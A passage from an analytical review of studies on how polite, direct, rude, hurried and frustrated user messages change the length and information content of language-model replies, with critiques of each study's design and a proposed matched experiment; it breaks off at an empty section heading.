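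According to the researchers, the profiles' curves differ mainly in height, not slope, so some profiles got more information than others in text of the same length. In the table's one comparison at nearly equal length, DeepSeek gave hyperpolite users 69.9 words and impolite users 66.2, but the impolite users got 15% fewer nuggets. On Llama, impolite users got as many nuggets as hyperpolite users, in slightly fewer words.

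### Courtesy or curiosity

In *Full Paper at CHIIR 2026*, the University of Regensburg's announcement of the study, Kilian (2026) describes it as an investigation of "how user politeness affects AI responses". The simulation compares the five profiles fairly, because everything else about the set-up was the same. But it doesn't isolate politeness, because each profile also determines how often the user asks something and how soon they move on.

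When the cook is scoring and salting the duck skin, a hyperefficient user may write "next", which leaves the assistant almost nothing to add. An engagement-seeking user may ask how deep to cut and why scoring helps the fat render, and will get two explanations, with more words and more facts. The user would have received them just as surely by asking the same questions rudely.

The average length for a profile a can be written as

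L(a) = Σ P(q | a) × L(a, q),

where q stands for what the user does at a step (asks nothing, asks one practical question, asks two science questions and so on), P(q | a) is how often users with that profile do it, and L(a, q) is the average length of the assistant's text when they do. An effect of tone would be a change in L(a, q). The study reports L(a), which also changes whenever P(q | a) does.

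Suppose an assistant ignores tone and answers every question with 40 words and 1.5 nuggets. One user asks a single question per step. Another asks a second question at half of the steps, and each second answer adds only one new nugget because it partly repeats the first. The second user averages 60 words and 2 nuggets per step, which is 50% more words and 33% more nuggets than the first user gets. Extra questions alone could therefore produce a pattern much like the published results. Density falls in this example because the two replies are added together and repeated facts are counted once.

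The type of question also matters. In the human experiment, Frummet and colleagues found that replies to questions about science, history or the reasons for a step averaged 1.58 nuggets, against 0.79 for practical questions. At that rate, one more such question every three steps would add about 0.53 nuggets per step, close to the entire 0.57 gap between engagement-seeking and hyperefficient users on DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because people wrote the replies in the human experiment and a different model counted the nuggets. Science and history questions were also more likely to trigger the scripted apology, which adds words but no facts. If curious profiles asked more of these questions, the replies they received would look padded for a reason unrelated to courtesy.

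The design included some control, since all the profiles drew on the same stock of prepared questions and could ask at most two per step. But Elsweiler and colleagues do not describe giving every profile the same questions at the same steps, and the profile influenced whether the user asked anything. Their paper summarises the prompts instead of quoting them, and it does not report how many questions of each type each profile asked. The study's logs record each turn's speaker and question type, so a reanalysis could compare replies to the same question.

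The limit also applied to questions, not messages. A hyperpolite user who answers "that's interesting, thank you" without moving on may get "You're welcome!" and a reminder about the salt, and those words count towards the step's total. Courtesy would then increase the number of replies rather than the length of any one of them.

### What the pairs of profiles suggest

The comparison between engagement-seeking users and polite and engaged users is strong evidence against courtesy as the main cause of the differences in length. The polite and engaged users said "please" more and were generally more considerate, yet the engagement-seeking users got replies with 31% to 53% more words. This difference fits much better with the engagement-seeking users asking more questions.

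"Hyperpolite" and "polite and engaged" users are both courteous, so comparing them looks more like a test of the amount of courtesy. Hyperpolite users got 28% to 39% more words but only 4% to 15% more nuggets, as one would expect if models answer pleasantries with pleasantries. But the one hyperpolite person also asked questions frequently, and a simulated user who copies that person will too. That person never used the word "please", so the comparison doesn't test its effect. If anything, the results suggest that more effusive users get more text with little more information in it, but they don't show whether the thanks or the questions were responsible.

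The comparison between impolite and hyperefficient users is more useful. Both profiles are abrupt and hurry through the recipe, but the impolite one adds complaints and insults. Impolite users got 47% to 55% more words than hyperefficient users, but only 9% to 13% more nuggets. Curiosity is unlikely to explain the difference, since the impolite profile moves on without engaging. This is the best evidence in the study that something about the manner of a message can lengthen the reply, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the insults. "This is irrelevant!" is a complaint about the previous answer, and an assistant might reasonably apologise and try again at length even if the user had complained kindly.

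Polite and engaged users also got 18% to 26% more words and 9% to 18% more nuggets than hyperefficient users. On DeepSeek, both increases were about 18%, so those users got more text with no loss of density. Asking more questions would easily produce this pattern.

### Simulated users are not people

Before the main run, two linguists read 50 test conversations and tried to identify the simulated profile behind each. They were right 92% and 96% of the time. This shows that the profiles differed in the intended direction, but not that a simulated hyperefficient user writes like the 16 people in that group.

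Studies in other settings give some reason to doubt that simulated users write like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were polite, compared with 15.3% of humans' turns, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% for humans. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns and humans in 9.8%. If the cooking simulation had the same tendencies, even its curt users may have been chattier and asked more questions than real people who type "next".

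Another problem is that changing one trait of a simulated person tends to change others. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had simulated users discuss a book or film with an assistant instructed either to praise it or to disparage it. They then asked the users about traits that the chat could not change, such as race and citizenship. On several models, the answers depended on which assistant the user had talked to. The model playing the user apparently inferred what sort of person would have that conversation, and played that person. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat such experiments as observational by default, like a survey that compares people who already differ.

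The cooking study varies the simulated user directly, so the parallel is not exact, but the risk is if anything more obvious. A model told to be effusively polite might also play someone with less cooking experience or more time to spare. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found such spillovers in all 13 models they tested. For example, changing a simulated person's appetite for risk could also change which colour of phone case they picked.

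They tried to prevent this on five open-weight models. Stating a definite colour preference left the spillover in at most 3.6% of the test cases, while stating that the person had no preference left it in 38% to 76%. Lin and colleagues likewise found that specifying traits closely related to the experiment often reduced the drift, while adding general demographic details sometimes made it worse. Neither team studied politeness, but their results suggest that an instruction such as "be polite but otherwise ordinary" would not keep a simulated cook's curiosity constant. Scripting the questions would be safer. Researchers could use the stock of prepared questions to have every profile ask the same question at the same step, changing only the wording, and measure the first reply on its own.

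## The same request made politely or directly

Two studies come closer than the cooking simulation to changing only how a request is phrased, and their results seem to conflict. Polite requests drew slightly shorter replies than direct ones in one study, but fuller explanations in the other.

### Rewriting real prompts

Alavi and colleagues started from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that its makers gathered by offering people free access to ChatGPT. They drew 20,000 English prompts at random from the GPT-4 conversations, using only the first message of each. GPT-4-Turbo then did three jobs:

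1. It labelled each prompt polite or non-polite. "Please" counted as polite, and so did implicit courtesies such as "could you". Everything else was non-polite.
2. It rewrote each prompt in the opposite tone, with instructions to keep the meaning and change as little else as possible. "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" A polite request for stevia-free protein powder lost its "Can you please".
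3. It answered both versions, and the researchers recorded the number of output tokens.

The researchers dropped any pair whose versions differed in length by more than five tokens, which left 15,961 pairs. "Non-polite" prompts were only those without softening, so the result applies mainly to direct requests and provides little evidence about insults.

Polite versions drew 483.4 tokens on average and non-polite versions 495.7, a gap of 12.4 tokens or 2.5%. The paper's main estimate is a little larger, at 14.4 tokens, because it adjusts for the length of the prompt. Polite prompts were 2.0 tokens longer, and each extra prompt token went with about 1.02 extra tokens of reply:

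12.4 + (2.0 × 1.02) ≈ 14.4.

This adjustment for prompt length is questionable. Longer prompts tend to get longer replies because they ask for more, but "could you" doesn't ask for anything more. Adding words is also part of softening a request. The better estimate of the effect of adding a few polite words is 12.4.

Both figures are small, at 0.04 and 0.05 of the standard deviation in reply length. Twelve tokens are roughly nine English words, which would contain less than a quarter of a nugget at the densities Elsweiler and colleagues reported for cooking advice. No reader would notice this difference, but a company paying for millions of replies might. The paper uses it to estimate OpenAI's extra revenue.

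The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the standard error, the 95% range for the adjusted figure is about 8 to 21 tokens. The true range is probably narrower, because the regression treats all 31,922 replies as unrelated, but replies to the same request usually have similar lengths.

### Which courtesies and which tasks

The next table shows the adjusted difference for each task, with approximate ranges. The paper gives its task figures relative to a baseline task, apparently classification, so the table converts them into separate estimates.

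| Pairs | Extra tokens for the polite version | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4 | −21 to −8 |
| "Please" or "thank you" | −16.1 | −24 to −8 |
| Implicit courtesy | −10.9 | −21 to −1 |
| Text generation | −21.2 | −31 to −11 |
| Classification | −20.7 | −37 to −4 |
| Summarization | −18.5 | −38 to +1 |
| Technical tasks | −8.1 | −25 to +9 |
| Information seeking | −3.9 | −18 to +10 |
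| Editing and rewriting | −1.5 | −22 to +19 |

Explicit courtesy had a larger estimated effect than implicit courtesy, but the ranges overlap too much for this to be evidence of a real difference. The explicit group consists almost entirely of prompts with "please". Counting "thank you" added only 18 replies to a group of about 20,800, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of saying "thank you".

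The researchers checked GPT-4-Turbo's politeness labels against LIWC, a program that scores text with fixed word lists. The two methods agreed on 81% of prompts. Among those, polite versions got replies that were 14.9 tokens shorter, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4-Turbo's labels alone.

Alavi and colleagues conclude that the effect doesn't vary by task. None of the tasks differs significantly from the baseline, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect is the same across tasks. The effect is clearest for text generation, such as writing the cricket critique. For information seeking, which would include "Explain quantum entanglement", the estimated effect is only four tokens, and the data are compatible with polite requests drawing slightly longer replies. The gap between these two tasks just misses statistical significance. With six tasks to compare, it could easily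 be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the average effect applies to explanations.

### Who wrote the polite versions

Only 20.8% of the original prompts were polite, so in about four out of five pairs, a person wrote the non-polite version and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the polite one. If the model changed anything else while rewriting, the effect of that change would look like an effect of politeness.

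*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in a related setting. The researchers had language models rewrite chat replies to change one quality, such as sentiment, and measured how a reward model's score changed. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too, whichever quality it was asked to change. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore measured the effect of better spelling along with the effect of sentiment.

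GPT-4-Turbo seems to have made similar corrections. Alavi and colleagues read 100 of the pairs they had excluded and found that the larger differences in length came mainly from corrected grammar. Smaller corrections could have stayed within the five-token limit. The researchers got consistent results when they put the excluded pairs back, but those pairs contain even more corrections, so the concern remains.

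It is possible to work out how large this problem would need to be. Suppose that rewriting a prompt shortens the reply by r tokens, whatever the tone. This would affect the polite side in 79.2% of pairs and the non-polite side in 20.8%, creating a false gap of

(0.792 − 0.208) × r = 0.584r.

r would have to be about 21 tokens, or 4% of a typical reply, to explain the entire gap of 12.4 tokens. That is not implausibly large, but there is no direct evidence for it. Rewriting could also lengthen replies, in which case politeness would have a bigger effect than the study found.

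The existing data could show whether politeness or rewriting shortens the replies. If politeness does, the polite version should get the shorter reply both in the roughly 12,600 pairs with a non-polite original and in the 3,300 with a polite one. If rewriting does, the polite version should get the longer reply in the second group. The paper's analysis of length doesn't include this comparison.

### Whether the extra tokens contained anything

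The researchers did separate originals from rewrites when they asked people to judge quality. Each of 401 participants saw one prompt and its reply, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the reply was "high quality". The 20 prompt-reply pairs left out technical, political and sensitive topics. Replies to polite prompts averaged 5.26 and replies to non-polite prompts 5.37, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.42). Replies to original prompts averaged 5.42 and replies to rewritten ones 5.21, which was not significant either.

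These ratings make a large difference in quality unlikely, at least for these 20 requests. They can't show that two replies contain the same information, because no participant saw both.

Alavi and colleagues also searched for words and short phrases that tended to disappear when the tone changed. They found mostly common words such as "have", "more" and "other", and concluded that the extra text is largely paraphrase. But this search would miss most lost facts. If one reply about cricket mentions the length of an innings and the paired reply doesn't, the missing words are specific to cricket and won't recur across thousands of other pairs. The average similarity of 0.78 between paired replies doesn't rule out lost facts either. Nobody counted nuggets, so the experiment shows a small effect on length but doesn't show whether density changed.

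### Elaborated and task-focused replies

Sato's *The Impact of Question Styles on Response Characteristics* examines how replies are organised, not how long they are. In October 2024, ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+ and Gemini Advanced answered questions in Japanese about how image generators work. Claude also played the questioners. As "Mr. A", it had to use polite and honorific Japanese, apologise for asking and express thanks. As "Mr. D", it had to omit all of this and use commands such as "Explain". Each session had three questions and answers, and Sato copied the text between the questioner and the model under test.

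According to Sato, polite questions drew replies that gave context before details. A typical reply began by saying that image generators can make high-quality pictures from text and have uses in many fields, before explaining the technology. Direct questions drew replies that began with the core answer, such as "Image generation AI mainly uses a technology called diffusion models", and added further information where needed.

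Politeness had a similar effect on replies to questions about how to write a prompt for an image generator. The reply to the polite version covered what prompts are for, then techniques for writing them, then advice on using them well, while the reply to the direct version began with the main principles and then gave examples. When the question was how the latest image generators compare, the reply to the polite version included some history of the technology, and the reply to the direct version went straight to the main differences.

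ChatGPT began its replies to polite questions by saying it would first explain the basics. Claude tended to be systematic and academic in both conditions, but gave more detail when the question was polite. In reply to polite questions, Command R+ also offered a wider range of applications, and Gemini developed its metaphors at greater length.

If these descriptions are accurate, polite questions changed both the order and the scope of the information in the replies. Putting the background first would delay the answer without adding facts, but extra examples would probably add some.

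The evidence for the descriptions is thin. The study covers one topic, and the design implies only 24 replies if each model had one session in each style. Sato reports no word counts, fact counts or procedure for classifying replies without knowing which style prompted them. Some of the differences could also be chance variation between replies.

The paper prints one pair of sessions in full, both with Claude, and the first replies don't show the contrast clearly. Both begin with a sentence agreeing to explain and name diffusion models in the next. In the English translation, the reply to the direct question is longer, at roughly 310 words against 270. It names more components, such as the attention mechanism, while the reply to the polite question has an equation and a worked example about a red cat. One pair can't establish a trend in either direction, but it is odd that the printed example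 fits the general description so poorly.

The questions differ in content as well. Mr. D's first question asks only for the basic mechanism. Mr. A asks for this too, then adds a sentence requesting an overview of how text becomes an image. (Mr. D's question also begins with "Please" in the translation, although his instructions forbade polite language, so the Japanese original was presumably blunter.)

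The two sessions cover different topics by the second question, because Claude wrote each new question after reading the previous answer. Mr. A asks about training data and then bias, while Mr. D asks how far prompts can control an image and then asks for a comparison of three image generators. Sato reports that polite dialogues led to deeper insights, including the importance of ethical considerations, but in the printed session ethics came up largely because Mr. A asked about bias. Only the first replies can be even roughly compared for tone, and they too answer slightly different questions.

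### How both results can hold

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. A reply that gives background before the answer can be the same length as one that gives the answer first, or a few words shorter. Alavi and colleagues wouldn't have detected a change in order, and Sato couldn't have detected a 2.5% change in length by reading a couple of dozen replies.

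The amount of courtesy also differed greatly. The WildChat rewrites had a five-token limit, so they added or removed a "please" or a "could you". Mr. A apologised, used honorifics and explained what he wanted to learn. He sounds like a student who needs some background, which a "please" alone doesn't suggest.

The kind of request may matter too. All of Sato's questions asked for information, and the WildChat estimate for requests of that kind was close to zero. Perhaps polite wording slightly shortens essays and other generated text, while a deferential question gets a more elaborate explanation. The studies also used different models and languages, so several other explanations fit equally well.

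The WildChat result is much better supported because it rests on thousands of requests and a definite measurement. Sato's contrast is best treated as a plausible hypothesis that would be easy to test.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have since replaced GPT-4-Turbo and the models in Sato's experiment, and no one seems to have directly replicated either study on 2026's leading models. The closest 2026 experiments don't resolve the disagreement.

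Kumar and Dobariya found that all four of their models used more tokens to answer a multiple-choice question after a polite introduction than after a neutral one. The increase ranged from 3% on GPT-4o to 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This is the opposite of the WildChat result, but the neutral introduction asked for "the single letter" of the right answer, while the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question "carefully". These length cues could account for the entire increase.

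Mehta and colleagues compared friendly and direct prompts on five models. They don't report reply lengths, but the table gives two of their relevant scores for English prompts with no earlier conversation.

| Model | Conciseness, friendly | Conciseness, direct | Depth, friendly | Depth, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.107 | 0.925 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.102 | 0.286 | 0.383 | 0.660 |
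| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.143 | 0.395 | 0.308 | 0.807 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.322 | 0.240 | 0.428 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3 | 0.388 | 0.103 | 0.345 | 0.643 |

Conciseness, the rough counterpart of density, was higher for direct prompts on two models and for friendly prompts on three. Depth, which is meant to measure the richness of topics, was higher for direct prompts on all five. Mehta and colleagues describe Sato's results as consistent with their own, but the depth scores differ in the opposite direction.

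Neither score can be relied on. Depth measures how widely a reply's wording varies within groups of similar text, not how much a reader learns from it. The published tables also contain at least one error. Gemini's eight scores for condescending prompts with no earlier conversation match its scores for friendly prompts after a polite conversation to three decimal places. Two separate sets of 100 replies would almost never produce eight matching scores.

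### A matched test that counts nuggets

A better experiment would combine the careful matching of the WildChat study with a count of what each reply contains. It could work like this:

1. Write each request in four versions: "Explain X", "Please explain X", "Can you explain X?" and "Can you please explain X?" Šekrst and Karlić code the form of a request separately from its politeness markers. Many rewrites in the WildChat study, including the cricket one, changed both at once. Four versions would show whether the "please" or the question form makes the difference. Apologies and thanks could be separate additions.
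2. Make sure that every version has the same kind of author. If the requests come from real users, researchers can borrow the solution of Reber and colleagues and rewrite twice. A model turns a direct prompt into a polite one, then turns that back into a direct one, and the experiment compares the two rewrites. Corrected typos should then appear on both sides. This works only if the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and if those changes don't alter the effect of tone itself.
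3. Collect several replies to each version, with no earlier messages and no scripted follow-up questions. Count only the visible words.
4. Build one list of nuggets for each request from all the replies to it, and mark the vital ones. Whoever counts the nuggets in a reply, whether a person or a model, shouldn't see the prompt.
5. Compare versions of the same request with each other, on words, nuggets and nuggets per 100 words. Where one version draws longer replies, calculate the marginal density.

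Researchers could also use the list of vital nuggets to measure Sato's contrast, by counting the words before the first vital nugget. If polite requests lead to more words before that point but the same nuggets overall, the model is only putting the background first. If the total number of nuggets rises too, the user is getting a fuller explanation.

An experiment would need about 1,750 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-token difference, about as small as the effect in WildChat. This assumes the same spread of lengths as in WildChat, one reply per version and a correlation of 0.8 between the lengths of paired replies. Without that correlation, the experiment would need almost 8,800 requests. Collecting several replies per version or choosing requests that usually get answers of similar length would reduce these numbers.

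## Rude, threatening and hurried requests

People who insult a chat model are often also in a hurry, annoyed by its last answer, or tired of long replies. Any of these can change the length of the next reply, so an experiment on rudeness has to separate their effects from that of rudeness itself. The most detailed experiment, which Kumar and Dobariya published in July 2026, often combines several of these factors in the same sentence, but its figures are still useful because its seven tones mix rudeness and impatience in different ways.

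### Seven tones and 570 questions

Kumar and Dobariya took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They put one of seven prefixes, each 18 to 25 words long, before the unchanged questions. They also used a system instruction (text from the developer that comes before the user's message) to tell the model to act as a tutor, show its reasoning step by step and finish with the letter of its answer. They ran each combination of question and prefix ten times on each of four models, which produced about 160,000 replies. The table gives the replies' average length in output tokens.

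| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |
| Spread, as % of the longest | 23.2% | 13.1% | 23.0% | 44.3% |
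| Range of accuracy, in points | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

On GPT-4o, the rude prefix produced the shortest replies and the highest accuracy (89.0%), so the model could pick the right answer letter without whatever those replies left out.

The differences in length were statistically significant on the three models that Kumar and Dobariya could test (p < 0.001). But their tests treat the ten runs as the sample, and every run used the same 570 questions. The tests therefore show that the same questions would give similar averages again, not that other questions would. Flash Lite could not be tested this way because it gave identical results in all ten runs. Comparing the tones question by question would have solved both problems. They had already done this for Flash Lite's accuracy in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), an earlier paper on the same four models.

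### The instructions inside the prefixes

Most of the prefixes contain an instruction as well as a tone.

| Tone | Social content | Wording that could change the length |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "your infinite wisdom exceeds all human logic" | "grace me with your insight" |
| Very polite | A greeting and good wishes | "help me with this problem" |
| Polite | "Please" and thanks | "evaluate the text of this question carefully" |
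| Neutral | None | "Provide the single letter" |
| Rude | "Do not waste my time" | No "extra text"; "answer it immediately" |
| Very rude | "Are you completely stupid?" | "right now without any useless commentary" |
| Threatening | A wrong answer means permanent termination | "answer this instantly" |

Four of the prefixes (neutral, rude, very rude and threatening) tell the model to be brief or quick, and the three friendly ones don't. On GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and Flash Lite, these four prefixes got the four shortest average replies, even though the neutral one isn't rude. Reply length on these models therefore tracks the instruction to be brief or quick at least as closely as it tracks politeness.

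These instructions also contradict the system instruction, which asks for step-by-step reasoning. The models mostly followed the system instruction, since even the shortest average reply was 223 tokens and a single letter would take one or two. Some of the differences between models may come from how each one handled the conflict. GPT-4o wrote least when the user banned extra text, and Flash Lite wrote least when the user asked for a single letter.

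Some comparisons keep the instructions roughly constant, and others only indicate how the instructions might affect the replies. The percentages below come from the unrounded averages.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic against very polite | +1.5% | −0.5% | +3.7% | −1.8% |
| Very rude against rude | +16.7% | +6.6% | +10.0% | +10.2% |
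| Very rude against neutral | −3.5% | +5.1% | −0.3% | +49.1% |
| Rude against very polite | −22.0% | −13.1% | −18.9% | −16.5% |
| Threatening against very polite | −8.7% | −10.6% | +5.4% | −18.9% |

The clearest comparison is between the sycophantic and very polite prefixes, because neither contains an obvious length cue. Switching from the very polite prefix to the sycophantic one changed reply length by less than 4% in either direction.

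The rude and very rude prefixes both demand an immediate answer and ban surplus text, but only the very rude one calls the model stupid. The very rude prefix drew longer replies than the rude one on all four models. On GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano, even the lowest of its ten average reply lengths was above the highest for the rude prefix. If insults made models terse, the very rude prefix should have drawn shorter replies. However, the insult isn't the only difference between the prefixes. A ban on "extra text" is broader than a ban on "useless commentary", which still allows useful commentary, and the very rude prefix also tells the model not to get the question wrong.

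The largest consistent reduction is between the very polite and rude prompts, but their instructions also differ the most, so this comparison provides hardly any evidence about rudeness itself. The threatening prefix combines a demand for speed with a penalty for mistakes, which could have opposite effects. It produced the longest replies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it includes the word "instantly".

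The July experiment also had no condition without a prefix, so there is no baseline for saying that a tone lengthened or shortened replies. It tested only one wording of each tone, and a result for one threat clearly need not hold for another. In Dobariya and Kumar's earlier paper, where the threats included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you", GPT-5-nano's accuracy was 71.2% with threats and 82.4% in the neutral condition. In the July experiment, it was 86.9% with the threat and 86.4% with the neutral prefix, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

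### A few very long replies

The averages for the two Gemini models may also depend on a handful of replies. After the neutral prefix, Flash Lite answered one physics question with 10,358 tokens, which adds 18 tokens to the average for 570 questions. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* page, the model can write up to 65,536 tokens, and one reply of that length would add 115. Flash Lite's replies to polite prompts averaged 973 tokens more than its replies to neutral ones. Eight or nine replies at the limit could produce that gap, even if all the others were equally long in both conditions.

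The run-by-run results for Gemini 2.5 Flash look very much as if this happened. Its ten averages for the very rude tone fall into two groups, with five between 726 and 756 tokens and five between 842 and 873. The averages for the threatening tone split similarly, with five between 877 and 909 and five between 976 and 1,013. The groups are 118 tokens apart for the very rude tone and 102 for the threatening tone, or roughly 67,000 and 58,000 tokens in total over 570 questions. If Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same limit as Flash Lite, one reply that ran to about the limit in some runs and stopped normally in others would cause jumps of this size. The neutral averages all stay between 790 and 810.

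This is my inference from the published averages, not something Kumar and Dobariya discuss. They report means without medians, so their paper can't show whether tone changed the typical Gemini reply or only the chance of an occasional enormous one. The bill would be about the same either way, but the effect on a user would be very different. The entire spread between tones on Gemini 2.5 Flash is 217 tokens, and two replies at the limit would add more than that to an average. The GPT-4o results are more reliable because the ten averages for each tone stay within 20 tokens of each other.

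### What the shorter replies left out

Kumar and Dobariya read some of Flash Lite's replies to find out what the extra text was doing. They found 25 questions that the model got right after the neutral prefix and wrong after the rude one. In about 20 of these, the model took a shortcut to a plausible wrong option after the rude prefix. They also report that the model reviewed the options at the end of its replies after the neutral prefix, but often failed to do so after the rude one. The three pairs of replies printed in the paper only partly support this account.

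The first question is about the shape of a thionyl chloride molecule, which is a trigonal pyramid. After the rude prefix, the model wrote 430 tokens, overlooked a pair of electrons on the sulfur atom, and chose a flat triangle. After the neutral prefix, it first made the same mistake and chose the same answer. It then wrote that it should re-evaluate "more carefully", worked through the charges on each atom, found the missing pair and corrected itself, using 1,280 tokens in total. The additional 850 tokens included this correction, which was the most useful part of the reply. After the rude prefix, the model went through the four options at the end, but it only compared them with its mistaken result and did not attempt the problem again.

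The next pair concerns a cannon on a truck that moves forward at 5 metres per second. The cannon fires at 50 metres per second, and the question is which angle sends the ball furthest. After the rude prefix, the model called the truck's speed irrelevant and gave the textbook answer of 45°, in 435 tokens. After the neutral prefix it took 10,358 tokens to choose 49°, which is the answer in the benchmark's key. Kumar and Dobariya present this as more careful reasoning, but the calculation is wrong. The distance is proportional to

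sin θ × (5 + 50 cos θ),

which comes to 28.536 at 45° and 28.530 at 49°. The long reply gives 28.5485 for 49°. The best angle is actually about 47°, and of the two options 45° is better by a few centimetres in nearly 300 metres. The short reply's reasoning was also faulty, since the truck's speed does affect the best angle. But some 9,900 additional tokens bought the user a slip in arithmetic that happened to match a faulty key.

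The last question, from a business ethics exam, is missing most of its text. It contains only the words "Cultural homogenization" and four combinations of numbers, such as "1,2,3", without the statements the numbers refer to. After the rude prefix, the model pointed this out in 126 tokens and declined to choose. After the neutral prefix, it also identified the problem, but then made up four statements, judged which were true, made up four more, and chose the option marked correct in the answer key. This reply took 974 tokens, nearly all of them about the invented statements. The shorter reply would have been more useful to a student with a misprinted exam paper. In the longer one, the model justified guessing by citing "the constraint to provide a single letter", so the length cue in the neutral prefix seems to have made that reply longer.

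So the extra text contained one real correction, one miscalculation and one guess. A count of correct answers treats all three as improvements.

The three pairs are also unrepresentative. In each, the rude reply is shorter, but on average Flash Lite wrote 35% more after the rude prefix than after the neutral one. It must therefore have written long replies to the rude versions of other questions, which the paper doesn't describe. The two accuracy figures also imply that about eight questions showed the opposite pattern, with a right answer after the rude prefix and a wrong one after the neutral prefix, but the paper prints none of them.

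### Hurry without insults

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested urgency on its own. They gave six open-weight models 2,017 questions on everyday science, school mathematics and graduate-level science. They asked each question once as normal and once with an urgent sentence at the end, drawn at random from a list of ten. None of the ten is insulting, and some are courteous, such as "Can you please answer this as fast as possible?"

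Urgency reduced the token count by an average of 10.6% on the everyday science questions, 8.4% on the mathematics and 5.5% on the graduate-level science. It fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The largest reduction was for Qwen2.5-72B on everyday science, from 206 tokens to 164, while its accuracy went from 96.4% to 96.2%. Accuracy on the two easier sets never changed by more than about a percentage point. On the hardest set it rose slightly for all six models, by up to four points, but that is only eight answers out of 198.

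These reductions suggest that impatience could account for much of the apparent effect of rudeness. The threatening prefix in the July experiment demands an instant answer but doesn't ban extra text. Replies to it were on average 8% shorter than replies to the very polite prefix, which is about the same reduction as urgency produced by itself. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that the threat added little. Replies to the rude prefix were 13% to 22% shorter than replies to the very polite one. The rude prefix both demands a quick answer and explicitly bans extra text, and the ban could easily account for the larger reduction.

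It is less clear why urgency shortens replies. Wang and colleagues call the effect "temporal empathy" and suggest that models may understand that longer replies take longer to produce. In another of their experiments, models usually identified which of two replies had taken longer to generate. However, the urgent sentences include phrases such as "quick reply", and the researchers acknowledge that models may simply have learned to associate "quick" with "brief", which would make urgency another length cue.

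In a third experiment, all four models tested wrote more per move under time pressure than without it. They had to find a bomb on a grid, and every token they wrote took time off the countdown. QwQ-32B, for instance, wrote 2,624 tokens per move in this version and 2,472 in a version with a treasure and no clock. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the greater difficulty of the bomb task. However, two of the models wrote less per move as time ran out.

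### Frustration without insults

Users can also be frustrated without being rude. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested the effect of frustration in November on eight models that take speech directly instead of a transcript. Some, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, were much newer than those in the July experiment. They prepared each of 353 tasks in four spoken versions, which combined neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice.

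A DeepSeek model wrote the frustrated wording. It had to make the user sound impatient and doubtful that the assistant would answer carefully, while keeping every detail of the task and adding no insults, threats or deadlines. One result reads, "Look, I need you to actually read this carefully." This wording removes most of the length cues in the July prefixes, but a request for care can still draw a longer reply.

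Luo and colleagues measured reply length on 89 writing tasks with checkable requirements, such as a file with four labelled sections. Frustrated wording made no detectable difference to length on any of the eight models. The estimates range from 15 words shorter to 17 words longer, with six of the eight showing shorter replies. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose replies to the neutral version averaged 144 words, the 95% range runs from 4 words shorter to 14 longer. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which averaged 163, it runs from 35 shorter to 8 longer. The study is good evidence against a very large effect, but on some models it would have missed a change of 10% or more. It could not have detected a difference as small as the 2.5% between polite and direct requests in the WildChat experiment. Tasks that specify the form of the reply also leave less room for tone to change its length.

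Frustrated wording didn't make the models noticeably more apologetic either. The researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "sorry", "I understand" and "happy to help". In the neutral version, these appeared in 1% to 8% of replies, depending on the model. Frustrated wording changed the rate by −1 to +6 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. An instruction to "Answer the audio task exactly" may have discouraged small talk. This was also the user's first turn, so the model had no earlier failure to apologise for.

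The models wrote about the same amount in response to frustrated wording, even though they often recognised the frustration. When Luo and colleagues asked them to label the speaker's tone, the models called the frustrated wording frustrated in 40% to 75% of clips, even when the voice was neutral. A frustrated voice also left length unchanged, but this is weak evidence that frustration has no effect, because the models rarely detected it in the voice. With neutral wording, they called the frustrated voice frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips, whereas human listeners judged short excerpts correctly 65% of the time.

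The effect of anger on reply length has had less attention. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a sentence expressing one of six emotions, including anger and disgust, before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. They did not measure length, but one of their tests used sentences such as "I am extremely angry", which express an emotion without asking for anything. Such a prefix would suit an experiment on length much better than one that also says how to answer.

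### Whether rudeness itself changes the length

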